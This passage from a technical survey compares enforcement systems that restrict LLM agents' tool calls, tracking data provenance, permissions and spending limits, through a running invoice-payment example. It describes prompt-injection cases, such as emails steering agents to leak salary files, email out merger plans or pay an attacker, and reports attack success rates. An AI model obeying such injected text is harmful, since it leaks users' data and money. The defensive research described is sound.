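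A very broad tool causes similar trouble even when every call passes through the enforcement point. With a shell, the agent can run any command the operating system allows, so one call can contain an entire program. The enforcement point receives a line of text such as `sh ./script.sh`, but the effects depend on the script's contents, the current directory and the programs installed. Several of the 17 advisories involved these details. Checking a fingerprint of the script would detect a rewritten file, but would not show what the script does or what other programs it starts. It is safer to give the agent a narrow tool such as send_payment, or to run the shell where the operating system restricts its access to files and the network.

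The enforcement point also can't stop harm that involves no tool call. *Progent* leaves such attacks out of scope, and ScopeGate doesn't restrict what the agent writes to its user. The stranger's email might lead the agent to tell the user, "Northwind has changed banks. Please send the $480 to this account instead." If the user believes this and makes the transfer in the bank's own app, the bank will accept it, because the user is entitled to pay anyone.

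## Rules that depend on earlier steps and the origin of data

Two tool calls can do harm together even if each would be right to allow alone. Suppose the user keeps a confidential salary file on the same computer, and the agent may read files and send email. The stranger's message leads the agent to read the salary file and then email its contents to an outside address. The enforcement point allows both calls because it checks each one separately, and the agent has permission to read the file and to send email.

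The enforcement point has to take into account that the agent read the salary file before it wrote the email. Forbidding either call would prevent the leak, but the agent also has to email a receipt to an outside accountant and may need to read the salary file to answer the user's question. Inspecting the email's text is unreliable because the agent could paraphrase or encode the salaries.

A rule can depend on what happened earlier, on where a value came from, or on how much authority earlier calls used up. The Northwind errand could involve all of these:

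| Record | A rule that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Earlier events | The agent may pay only after the user has confirmed the payee |
| Provenance | The payee's name must come from the user's request, not from an email |
| Authority used | The agent may pay Northwind once |

A log of the agent's steps and a record of its data's provenance can't replace each other. A log showing that the agent opened an email and then made a payment doesn't show whether the payee's name came from that email. Provenance can show that the name "Northwind" came from the user, but not whether the agent has already paid Northwind.

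Surapani and colleagues likewise separate two graphs that an enforcement point should consult together. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow. The stranger is not in the first graph because the user never delegated anything to them, but their email appears in the second as an influence on the payment.

### FORGE's graph of events

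FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built around Datalog, keeps a record of an agent's run and checks each security-sensitive action against it. The record consists of events, which are messages, tool calls and tool results. FORGE connects them through a happens-before relation, which shows which earlier events may have influenced a later one. Event X happens before event Y if:

- the same agent, user or tool produced X and then Y;
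- X is a message that Y's producer received before producing Y;
- X is a tool call and Y is its result, or an event whose producer had seen that result.

Chains of these steps count too. If two agents work in parallel and exchange nothing, FORGE doesn't treat one agent's events as influences on the other's, even if they happened earlier. The relation resembles one that Leslie Lamport defined for distributed systems in 1978.

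In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise an outside vendor's document and email the summary to the user. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an attacker.

1. The user sends the request (e1).
2. The agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document (e2).
3. The tool returns the document, including the attacker's instruction (e3).
4. The agent calls the tool to read a confidential internal file (e4).
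5. The tool returns that file (e5).
6. The agent tries to send an email to an outside address (e6).

FORGE holds the email back while it gathers facts about the events, the dependencies between them, and the surrounding system, such as which files are confidential. In the notation used for the payment rules, the main facts are:

```
external_send(e6).
untrusted_input(e3).
sensitive_input(e5).
depends_on(e6, e3).
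depends_on(e6, e5).
```

The policy attaches labels to events and blocks an outgoing message that carries both of them:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).

secret(E)  :- sensitive_input(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).

deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

The vendor's document is tainted and the internal file is secret. The email depends on both, so it receives both labels, and the last rule denies it. The labelling rules are recursive because influence can pass through any number of steps. If the agent had copied the file into a note and a second agent had summarised the note, the summary would still be secret.

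If an email to an outside partner summarised only the vendor's document, it would be tainted but not secret, so the last rule would not apply. The rule also wouldn't apply to the summary the user requested, because that email doesn't go outside.

A policy can also contain rules that allow actions. As in Cedar, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. If no rule applies, the operator's chosen default applies. After a denial, FORGE gives the agent the reason so the agent can try something else.

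The same graph supports rules about the order of steps. In a case study on Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot Chat, the agent may publish code only if a passing security scan depends on every edit it made. Scanning before the last edit doesn't satisfy this rule, because the scan then doesn't depend on that edit.

### FORGE's results outside AgentDojo

To test for leaks, Palumbo and colleagues told an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini not to send out confidential data, then showed it a document claiming that a compliance audit required disclosure. The agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials under each of three configurations, and the agent still completed an ordinary email task every time. The mean time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent made further model calls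 after each refusal.

Another test used MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and medical conditions. One agent had to register and receive approval before querying a drug-label database. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it. They answered all 15 questions correctly in both conditions. With FORGE, the mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. FORGE's refusal message told the agent to keep requesting approval until it succeeded, so the test shows that FORGE can enforce a required step, but not that anyone assessed the requests.

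The largest test used 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, while Gemini's rate fell slightly.

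In the airline cases where FORGE refused at least one call, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, which suggests that the refusals steered agents away from mistakes. The benchmark misses some violations. In 17 trials without FORGE, agents looked up retail products before establishing the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials received full marks.

With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision, and the mean airline trial took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1.

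Like other enforcement points, FORGE can't govern actions that bypass it, such as a raw network connection opened by the agent's program. Its guarantee also depends on recording every relevant dependency, because a missing one can allow a leak. If a single operation starts several tasks at once, FORGE may decide before all of their events have reached the graph. Recording unnecessary dependencies can cause wrongful refusals.

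### CaMeL: planning before reading

FORGE leaves the agent free to read a malicious document and plan around it, then checks the resulting actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes it as a combination of Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern and the tracking of information flow. It has three parts:

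- A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
- A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text.

For the Northwind errand, the planning model might write:

```python
invoice = search_mail("Northwind March invoice")
amount  = extract("amount due in dollars", invoice)
if amount <= 500:
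    send_payment("Northwind", amount)
```

The planning model writes this program before the system reads any email, so the stranger's email can't add a line to it or change the payee. Willison's pattern protects the plan in this way, but it doesn't protect the values that pass through the plan. If the search returns a forged invoice, the forger can affect `amount`.

CaMeL therefore attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks these records by running a policy written as a Python function. A policy for email could require that every recipient has permission to read the text. The salary file's record would list only the user as a permitted reader, and text derived from the file would inherit that restriction, so the interpreter would refuse to email it to an outsider.

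*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal reason to trust such checks. It models such agents in a small programming language where values carry labels. In this language, changing untrusted data can't change any value that passes a test for being trusted. For example, if a policy requires a trusted payee, the wording of an email can't change who receives the money.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A program written in advance works for the Northwind payment, but not for a request such as "do whatever my landlord's email asks", where the user wants the email to determine the actions.

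CaMeL is also harder to add to an existing agent than a monitor such as FORGE, because it replaces the agent's usual way of working. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a comparison of defences, left CaMeL out of one of its benchmarks because a generic stand-in couldn't faithfully reproduce CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents by giving them separate channels for instructions and data. A value from a tool result can reach a second agent only through the data channel, which that agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter can also pass on the records of origin, but the evaluation used a policy with no real restrictions, so it tested only the separation of instructions from data.

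### FIDES and the spread of labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which lets the planning model work step by step and labels the information the model has received. Microsoft now offers FIDES in its Agent Framework. In Microsoft's version, each piece of content has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or restricted to particular users).

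When FIDES combines content, the result gets the more cautious label of each kind, so mixing trusted and untrusted text gives untrusted text, and mixing public and private text gives private text. The agent's context, meaning all the text the model is given, therefore becomes untrusted as soon as it includes one untrusted email. FIDES forbids the agent from making a consequential call from an untrusted context or sending confidential content to a destination that isn't cleared to receive it.

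These rules would stop the salary leak but also the Northwind payment, because a payment is a consequential call and the agent's context is untrusted after it reads the invoice. The payee's name came from the user, but a label on the whole context doesn't record that. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding selected tool results from the planning model, which keeps the model's context trusted for longer. Its designers report only a modest loss of utility on AgentDojo.

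### Why coarse tracking blocks legitimate work

To measure the effect of labelling the context as a whole, Palumbo and colleagues ran FIDES's policy inside FORGE and compared it with a policy that checks the origin of individual arguments. They ran AgentDojo's standard agent with GPT-4o five times on the full set of clean and attacked tasks, which the AgentCap tests also used. In every configuration below, AgentDojo repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

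| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The attack success rates leave out attacks in which FORGE blocked every call the attacker wanted. AgentDojo's scoring counts some of these attacks as successes, which gives 0.6% for FIDES's policy and 0.9% for the provenance policy. In all remaining successes, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its written answer, which involves no tool call.

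The 33.2% shows how much work a coarse label can block, but it isn't a fair measure of FIDES as a whole, because the standard agent doesn't use FIDES's own planner. Under FIDES's policy, FORGE refused at least one call in 287 of the 485 clean runs, and the agent finished the task in only 10 of those. Under the provenance policy, FORGE refused at least one call in 151 runs, and the agent finished the task in 36 of them.

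The provenance policy retains more utility because it can allow an action from a tainted context. It checks whether the user requested that kind of action, and whether the destination or target came from the user or another approved source. The Northwind payment would pass both checks even after the agent had read the stranger's email, but a payment to the stranger would fail. AgentCap also checks the origin of individual arguments, but it uses a simpler rule that refuses protected values that come only from untrusted text.

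Sometimes the right value appears only in tool output. If the user says "delete the largest file", the file's name comes from a directory listing. Every other name in the listing has the same origin, so a provenance check can't identify the right one. FORGE's policy therefore finds the largest file itself and requires the agent's choice to match.

After the agent deletes the largest file and reads the listing again, another file is the largest, and this rule would let the agent delete that one too. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that refuses the deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows a different file as the largest.

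The finer policy still lowered the completion rate on clean tasks by 21 percentage points compared with repeating the request alone, and by 11 points compared with the simple list of tools. Its mean running time was 7.70 seconds, compared with 5.93 for the repeated request alone, though the median rose by only about 6%. An operator might accept these losses to protect a bank account, but probably not a reading list.

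### When a wider permission breaks a task

Checking where data came from doesn't limit how often an agent may act. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language of the same name that combines checks on data with permissions that tool calls use up. The paper shows that widening such a permission can stop a legitimate task from working.

Their example involves deleting two objects, but the same thing can happen with payments. Suppose the agent should pay Northwind once and the accountant once. Each payment uses the first grant on the list that covers it and has uses left. An administrator then widens the first grant to cover either payee.

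| | Original list | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Grant 1 | Pay Northwind once | Pay Northwind or the accountant once |
| Grant 2 | Pay the accountant once | Pay the accountant once |
| Agent pays Northwind, then the accountant | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| Agent pays the accountant, then Northwind | Both succeed | The payment to Northwind fails |
| Agent pays the accountant twice | The second payment fails | Both succeed |

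If the agent pays the accountant first, that payment uses up grant 1, and grant 2 doesn't cover Northwind. The change breaks a legitimate task and also makes a double payment possible. Testing each payment separately would reveal neither problem, and a test in which the agent pays Northwind first would also pass.

A better way of choosing grants can't always prevent this. Suppose one grant allows a single call to either A or B, and another allows a single call to either A or C. The agent calls A first. If it will need B next, the monitor should use the second grant for A, and if it will need C, the monitor should use the first. The monitor has to choose before it sees the next call, so no fixed rule works for both tasks. Shivakumar and colleagues take this result from a 2006 paper by Adam Barth and John Mitchell on digital licences.

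Agenra keeps the simple first-match rule and checks proposed changes to the list. It tries to pair the old usage counts with the new ones so that any call that succeeds under the old list also succeeds under the new one and leaves the updated counts paired. If such a pairing exists, every sequence of calls that used to work will still work. Raising a usage limit always passes this test, as does adding a grant at the end of the list or swapping neighbouring grants when no call could use both.

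A change that breaks no existing task can still be unsafe. In the main example, an agent may send a report to Alice once, with a reviewer's approval. Raising that limit to two breaks no existing task, but it lets the agent send the report again if the reviewer approves a second time.

### What Agenra's proofs cover

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote Agenra's decision-making core in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs about changed permissions apply to the matching code that Agenra actually runs. They cover sequences of any finite length, addresses the agent discovers during the task, arbitrary message contents, reviewers' approvals and failed calls. A failed call still counts as a use, because the service may have acted before reporting the failure.

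The proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time and that tools and reviewers respond the same way under the old and new permissions. They also rely on unverified Python code to translate policies and run exactly the call that the Lean core approved. The application's developer must describe each tool's effects and data sources correctly. If a tool called "remove private fields" leaves a salary in the report, Agenra will still treat the report as public.

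Agenra identifies values by the call that produced them, not by their text. If a rule requires an email's body to come from the privacy filter, Agenra therefore rejects the same text from another source. FORGE's provenance policy accepts a destination if it appears in the user's request. This works for payees, since the name "Northwind" leads to the same account wherever the agent copied it from, but matching against the request can't show that text has been through a filter.

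On 51 policy changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, Agenra approved all 21 that kept every task working and none of the 30 that broke one. It also approved a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, which raised an agent's limit from five free messages to ten. Their model of Dyad differed from the real program, which refunds failed messages and resets the limit after a set time. Agenra may fail to approve a harmless change, since passing its test is sufficient but not necessary for a change to be harmless.

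Checking a change took about a tenth of a second. If that check is inconclusive, Agenra can search possible sequences of calls for forbidden results, but the search slows sharply as the sequences get longer. In the report example, searching up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching up to eight took 154 seconds.

In tests with live agents, Agenra did no better than a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand. Attacks led an unguarded Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and both guards reduced this to zero. Qwen completed its task in only 5 of 20 runs with Agenra, with the simple guard and with no guard. Agenra's advantage over the simple guard is therefore the ability to check changes to its rules in advance.

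To enforce the same limits in the report task with CaMeL's policy engine, Shivakumar and colleagues had to add their own code to count uses and track approvals. Both versions then gave the correct result in all 384 test sequences.

### Limits on totals

As with the ten forged $499 invoices, a $500 ceiling on each payment doesn't limit the total that the agent can spend. The bank could also limit the number of payments, and three payments of at most $500 can't exceed $1,500. If the user wants to spend at most $500 in total, however, the enforcement point has to add up the amounts:

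```
spent(T) :- T = sum A : { paid(_, A) }.
deny(P)  :- payment(P, A), spent(T), T + A > 500.
```

The underscore stands for each payment's identifier. Datalog treats identical facts as one, so without identifiers, ten payments of $499 would count as a single payment.

Palumbo and colleagues use a similar sum to make a coding agent run security scans regularly. FORGE blocks further edits once the unscanned changes exceed 1,000 lines. Because this rule counts only past edits, an agent with 900 unscanned lines can still add 5,000 more in one edit. That does little harm when the agent can scan the code later, but a payment is hard to reverse, so the payment rule above includes the proposed amount in its sum.

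Simultaneous requests can exceed a limit on total spending, just as they can use a single-use token more than once, so the server has to check the total and record the payment in one indivisible step, as Santos-Grueiro proposed for cancellations. Agenra avoids the problem by handling one call at a time and counting each use before the tool runs.

Delegation causes a similar problem because the rules for narrowing a token compare each child token with its parent, but not with its siblings. An agent with a $500 token could give five sub-agents $500 tokens. Each child token is valid, but together they permit $2,500. The user's limit holds only if all the sub-agents' payments count towards one shared total. If the agent can pay through two servers that keep separate totals, it can spend the limit twice.

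The total also needs a starting point. If it resets each session, an agent can spend the full limit every session, and if it never resets, a monthly budget runs out permanently. FORGE's Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so anyone who writes a monthly limit must handle dates explicitly.

Surapani and colleagues name bounds on combined effects as one of two main unresolved gaps in authorisation for agents. Spending is the easiest to limit because amounts can be added. Labels help when an agent splits one secret across several messages, since even a single line from the salary file is secret, but not when it combines facts that nobody labelled as secret. A few calendar entries might each reveal only that the user is busy, but together they could show weekly visits to a hospital.

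## Deriving permissions from a single task

A $500 limit on payments lets the agent pay Northwind's $480 invoice, but it also lets the agent pay Northwind $499 when the user hasn't asked for any payment. The limit is a general rule, set once and applied to all tasks. A task-scoped permission covers only the actions and arguments that one task requires, and it expires when the task ends. For the Northwind task, it would allow only a single payment of the March invoice.

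Users may well want both general limits and permissions specific to a task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general limits "access control" and reserves "authorisation" for what an agent may do on a user's behalf in one task. In its example, a $500 limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Few people would write a new policy for every request, so a system has to derive the permission from the request itself.

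### Choosing from permissions that already exist

The simplest method is to select from the permissions that a service already offers. MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with OAuth scopes. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it relies on containment between scopes (a scope for reading and sending mail contains one for reading only) and on an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. In its simplest form, such a program gives each scope s a cost c_s, sets x_s to 1 if it selects the scope and to 0 if it doesn't, and solves:

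```
minimise    the sum of c_s * x_s
subject to  each operation the task needs is in some scope with x_s = 1
```

If `mail:read` costs 1 and `mail:full` costs 5, a task that only reads the invoice gets `mail:read`.

There may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. Suppose the agent needs to read the user's calendar, and the service has two scopes that allow this. One also allows reading contacts, and the other also allows editing the calendar. Neither scope contains the other, so somebody has to decide which extra permission is worse. *Incomparable Minima* points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their best solution is unique.

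Even so, calculating permissions explicitly seems better than letting the agent choose them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more authority than necessary in over 30% of cases. But MiniScope can select only permissions that services offer, so the smallest scope for paying Northwind is still `payments:write`.

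### Having a model write the policy

Several systems set permissions narrower than a scope by having a language model write a policy for the task and ordinary code enforce it. Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, *Contextual Agent Security*) and Progent date from 2025. ToolFence (Li, Cao and Xiao, *ToolFence*) and IntentCap (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*) followed in 2026.

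| | What the model sees | What it writes | What ordinary code checks | When permissions can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The request, tool documentation and context that the developer trusts | Patterns for each command's arguments, with reasons | Each command against the patterns | Not during the task |
| Progent | The request and tools, later also tool results | Rules that allow or forbid calls | Each call, and whether a new policy allows more than the old one | Narrowing at once, widening after approval |
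| ToolFence | The request and reviewed tool descriptions | Permissions with a source for each sensitive argument and a number of uses | The tool, argument values, stage of the task and uses left | When a reviewer, usually a second model, approves a missing permission |
| IntentCap | The user's choices, tool schemas and other labelled inputs | Short-lived permissions called leases | Whether each field comes from its proper source and stays within the user's grant | With each lease, but never beyond the user's grant |

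Conseca's model writes the policy before the agent starts work. In the prototype, the model receives the date, the users' names and email addresses, and the names of files and folders, but no email text or file contents. For a request to answer urgent work emails, it wrote a policy that forbids deleting email and lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Each constraint has a reason in plain English, which a user can read before approving the policy. When the agent proposes a command that breaks a constraint, it receives the reason and can try something else.

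For the Northwind errand, Conseca could permit payments of up to $500 to Northwind, although the prototype's text patterns are awkward for expressing a numerical limit. It couldn't reduce the limit to $480 because its model never reads the invoice. And because it checks each command separately, it would allow the same payment twice.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform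 the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked the agent to follow such an email. The test was small and included only one attack, but it suggests that an agent can complete about as many tasks with task-specific policies as with a lax general one.

### When the task needs more than the first policy allows

Sometimes the agent learns only midway what a task requires. In *Progent*'s main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The model can permit only a search for that email based on the request alone. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent emails to Slack, so the agent then needs permission to read more emails and post the summary. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent therefore receives both the legitimate instructions and the attack in tool results.

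Progent updates its policy in two steps. After a tool call, a model first decides whether that call could justify an update, without seeing the result. If it could, the model reads the result and writes a new policy. A solver then compares the two policies, much as one can for Cedar. Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. The AAT draft places the same condition on child tokens. An update that would allow even one new call needs approval, including one that merely replaces one payee with another.

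After the agent reads Northwind's invoice, Progent could narrow "at most $500" to "exactly $480" without anyone's approval. Adding the stranger as a payee would need approval. But if the agent reads a forged invoice for $499 first, Progent could narrow the permission to "exactly $499" and then refuse the genuine payment until somebody approves a wider policy.

In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval. For the main result, however, Progent was set to accept every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The fall in attack success to 1.0% therefore depends mainly on the rules the model wrote, and doesn't show what the solver's check can prevent. The first policy alone, with no updates, had already reduced attack success to 2.5%.

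### Tying each argument to a source

Progent's rules restrict an argument's value, while ToolFence also restricts where the value may come from. For each sensitive argument, ToolFence's model can require an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record, or a value from the output of a particular earlier tool. It can leave other arguments unrestricted. Tool results can supply values that a permission calls for, but they can't create a permission. In one example, a user asks for a payment of $100 to BillPay, and ToolFence permits one payment of that amount to that recipient. If a tool result leads the agent to propose paying the $100 to Mallory instead, ToolFence refuses because the recipient doesn't match.

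None of these bindings can express "at most $500". The model could require the amount to come from the invoice, but an invoice for $4,800 would then satisfy the binding, so the $500 limit would need a separate rule.

If the agent proposes a call it has no permission for, a second model decides whether to add one. Its prompt contains the user's request, the tool and the required source of each argument, but not the arguments' values. After an approval, the agent must propose the call again, and ordinary code checks the values. ToolFence can reuse the form of an approved permission with new values in later sessions, which halved the number of reviews in one test.

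Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. With Qwen3-max as the agent's model, the results were:

| Benchmark | Where the attack arrives | Attack success rate, without and with ToolFence | Clean utility, without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
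| AgentLAB | Several records read during a long task | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

Across 15 combinations of benchmark and model, no other defence in the comparison had a lower attack success rate than ToolFence. Most of the protection came from its checks on arguments. When the researchers removed these checks in an ASB test with Llama3.3-70B, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. On 200 AgentDojo runs, ToolFence took 10.3 seconds per task, compared with 6.31 seconds without a defence and 81.7 seconds for CaMeL.

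AgentLAB's attacks are harder to stop because they spread a story across search results, emails and calendar entries until the attacker's action looks like a necessary step. The story can also mislead the reviewing model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this model may approve overly broad permissions.

IntentCap extends the restriction on sources to every field of a permission. It treats the user's request, workflow instructions, tool schemas, and results from the running environment as separate sources. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in the GitHub repository `org/proj`. The PDFs can supply numbers for the tables and text for the issue, but only the user can specify the repository.

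Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker may fully control the model that writes IntentCap's leases. The model must therefore show where in the user's request the repository's name appears, and ordinary code verifies this before the call. If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to propose `attacker/repo`, the model cannot point to that name in the request, and IntentCap refuses. An accepted lease allows one issue and then expires. Paying Northwind would be more complicated because the amount comes from an invoice. The user would have to authorise that invoice as the source of the amount.

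In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a set based on customer-service tasks. To test whether the distinction between sources matters, Zheng and colleagues treated all four kinds of source as one trusted kind. IntentCap then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. These results come from recorded events, and the researchers have yet to measure attack success against a running agent, the delay the checks add, or attacks that target the labelling of sources.

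All four systems check calls before they reach the service. The bank may therefore still accept a broad OAuth token after the task ends, even if every call during the task was correct. *CreepScope* (2026) accordingly distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over a permission's lifetime.

### Paying a quarter of a Citi balance from Chase

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, moves the check to the services. In its main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user can't approve an exact amount in advance, because it depends on a balance Citi hasn't reported yet. A fixed ceiling would also allow other amounts. Chase therefore works out a formula for the payment it should expect.

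The user first signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it, and the agent sends the signed text to Citi and Chase. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program, roughly as follows:

```python
bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
if bal > 1000:
    Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The program uses a restricted form of Python that allows tool calls, assignments, simple arithmetic, conditions and a few operations on lists, but no loops. A parser rejects anything else. If the model fails to produce a valid program in two more attempts, Chase asks the user before permitting any call for this task.

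Chase never runs the program. Instead, ordinary code extracts the parts that affect Chase's own call:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

Sharma and colleagues call this a natural-language slice, after program slicing, a technique for finding the parts of a program that affect one value. If the user had also asked for an email report, the program would contain a call to send it, but Chase's slice would not. Citi derives its own slice, from which it expects a request for the balance.

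The agent now asks Citi for the balance. This matches Citi's slice, so Citi returns the balance in a signed "envelope", which records both the value and how Citi obtained it:

```
value:      1200
expression: Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
signature:  Citi
```

The agent then asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, sets `bal` to 1,200, confirms that this is more than 1,000, and divides it by 4. The result is 300 and the accounts match, so Chase makes the payment.

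If a prompt injection leads the agent to request $301, Chase still calculates $300, so it withholds the payment and asks the user whether to transfer $301 to Citi. It would also ask before sending $300 to John's account. A false balance of $1,204 would make $301 the right amount, but the agent can't forge Citi's signature on that balance.

PAuth needs structured data for this calculation. In the Northwind errand, a model would have to extract the amount from the text of an invoice. PAuth represents such a result with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the payment server would ask the user. To avoid an interruption later, the agent could read the invoice first, rewrite the request as "Pay Northwind $480", and highlight the amount for the user to confirm. If a billing service supplied the amount in a signed envelope, the payment server could check it without asking the user.

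PAuth's rules also don't appear to limit how many times an agent can make the same call. Each rule specifies the tool, its arguments, the conditions and the earlier results they depend on, but not a number of uses. Sharma and colleagues expect servers to prevent an agent from replaying a call from another session. As with tokens, Chase would probably need its own record to stop a second $300 payment with the same envelope.

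### What PAuth trusts and what it reveals

PAuth doesn't trust the agent or the proxy that carries its messages, but it does rely on:

- an interface that shows the user the same text that they sign
- secure connections
- a language model at each service that translates the request correctly
- services that report their own data truthfully
- a user who reviews every request carefully

PAuth also reduces privacy. With OAuth, Chase would see only a transfer of $300, but with PAuth it sees the whole request and learns that the Citi balance is $1,200. Sharma and colleagues argue that a service needs the request to check the agent's calls, and that it receives another service's data only when a call depends on that data. But their software sends the text of each request to every connected server, so a shop or calendar that the user has connected would also receive their banking requests.

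### AuthBench

Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench to test whether PAuth permits what a task requires and stops everything else. It contains 100 tasks in banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping, most adapted from AgentDojo. Forty-four need at least three tool calls. The benchmark also has 634 off-task calls, which change an argument such as the payee, use a tool that the task doesn't need, or skip a condition.

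| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without extra approval | Off-task calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Fully specified | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" means PAuth prompted the user, so the result doesn't measure how many harmful calls a real user would approve. The results were the same in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, where the tools ran as separate MCP servers. GPT-4.1 wrote the programs for the main tests, and three other models also made no errors on the smaller sets of tasks they received. Writing the programs cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and type of task, and each service pays this separately.

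The choice of tasks favours PAuth. The researchers rewrote 29 tasks whose original wording required the agent to look for instructions elsewhere or left out a necessary value. In one, the user originally asked the agent to check and update next month's rent payment, and the new version adds that the payment should be $1,200. Somebody has to find that figure before PAuth can enforce it. The perfect score therefore applies when users specify everything in advance or confirm the details that an agent adds.

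The off-task calls are also a limited test. If a correct rule requires an exact payee and amount, any call with a different payee or amount will fail. The test therefore measures how well models translate clear requests more than how well PAuth resists attackers who study it. None of the attack types Sharma and colleagues list repeats a correct payment.

### A model writing the limits on a model

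*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) questions why Conseca should let a language model write a $500 limit if a model can't reliably keep to one. Conseca's guarantees depend on the assumption that its policy generator is safe. ScopeGate avoids this problem by using a fixed list, but the list can't adapt to a single task.

Conseca, ToolFence and PAuth all derive their first rules before the agent opens any emails or web pages for the task, so the policy writer doesn't read the attacker's text at that stage. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), likewise sets an upper limit on the agent's authority before any repository text or tool output is available. This protects the policy from most prompt injections, but the model can still misunderstand an honest request.

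An attacker's text can also get into material that the system trusts. Conseca trusts file names, and a stranger who emails an attachment may be able to choose one. In a ToolFence test, the full set of checks let through five of 285 unauthorised proposals, all from one task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, presented as a new landlord's. The isolation also ends when a policy has to change during the task, since Progent's model reads tool results to write an update.

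Another reply is that ordinary code makes the final decision. A solver or a pattern matcher doesn't follow instructions in a stranger's email, so the agent stays within the policy, but the policy may still be wrong. Progent's solver compares each new policy with the one before it, so if the first policy allows payments to anyone, the solver accepts a second that does the same. Conseca's sample policy has a smaller mistake. Its pattern for work addresses has to match only part of the recipient's address, so it would also accept `bob@work.com.example.net`.

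Even a sound policy can allow harmful combinations of commands. *Extending the Formalism* describes how an attacker-controlled agent could guess what Conseca permits and build a harmful plan from commands that each look acceptable.

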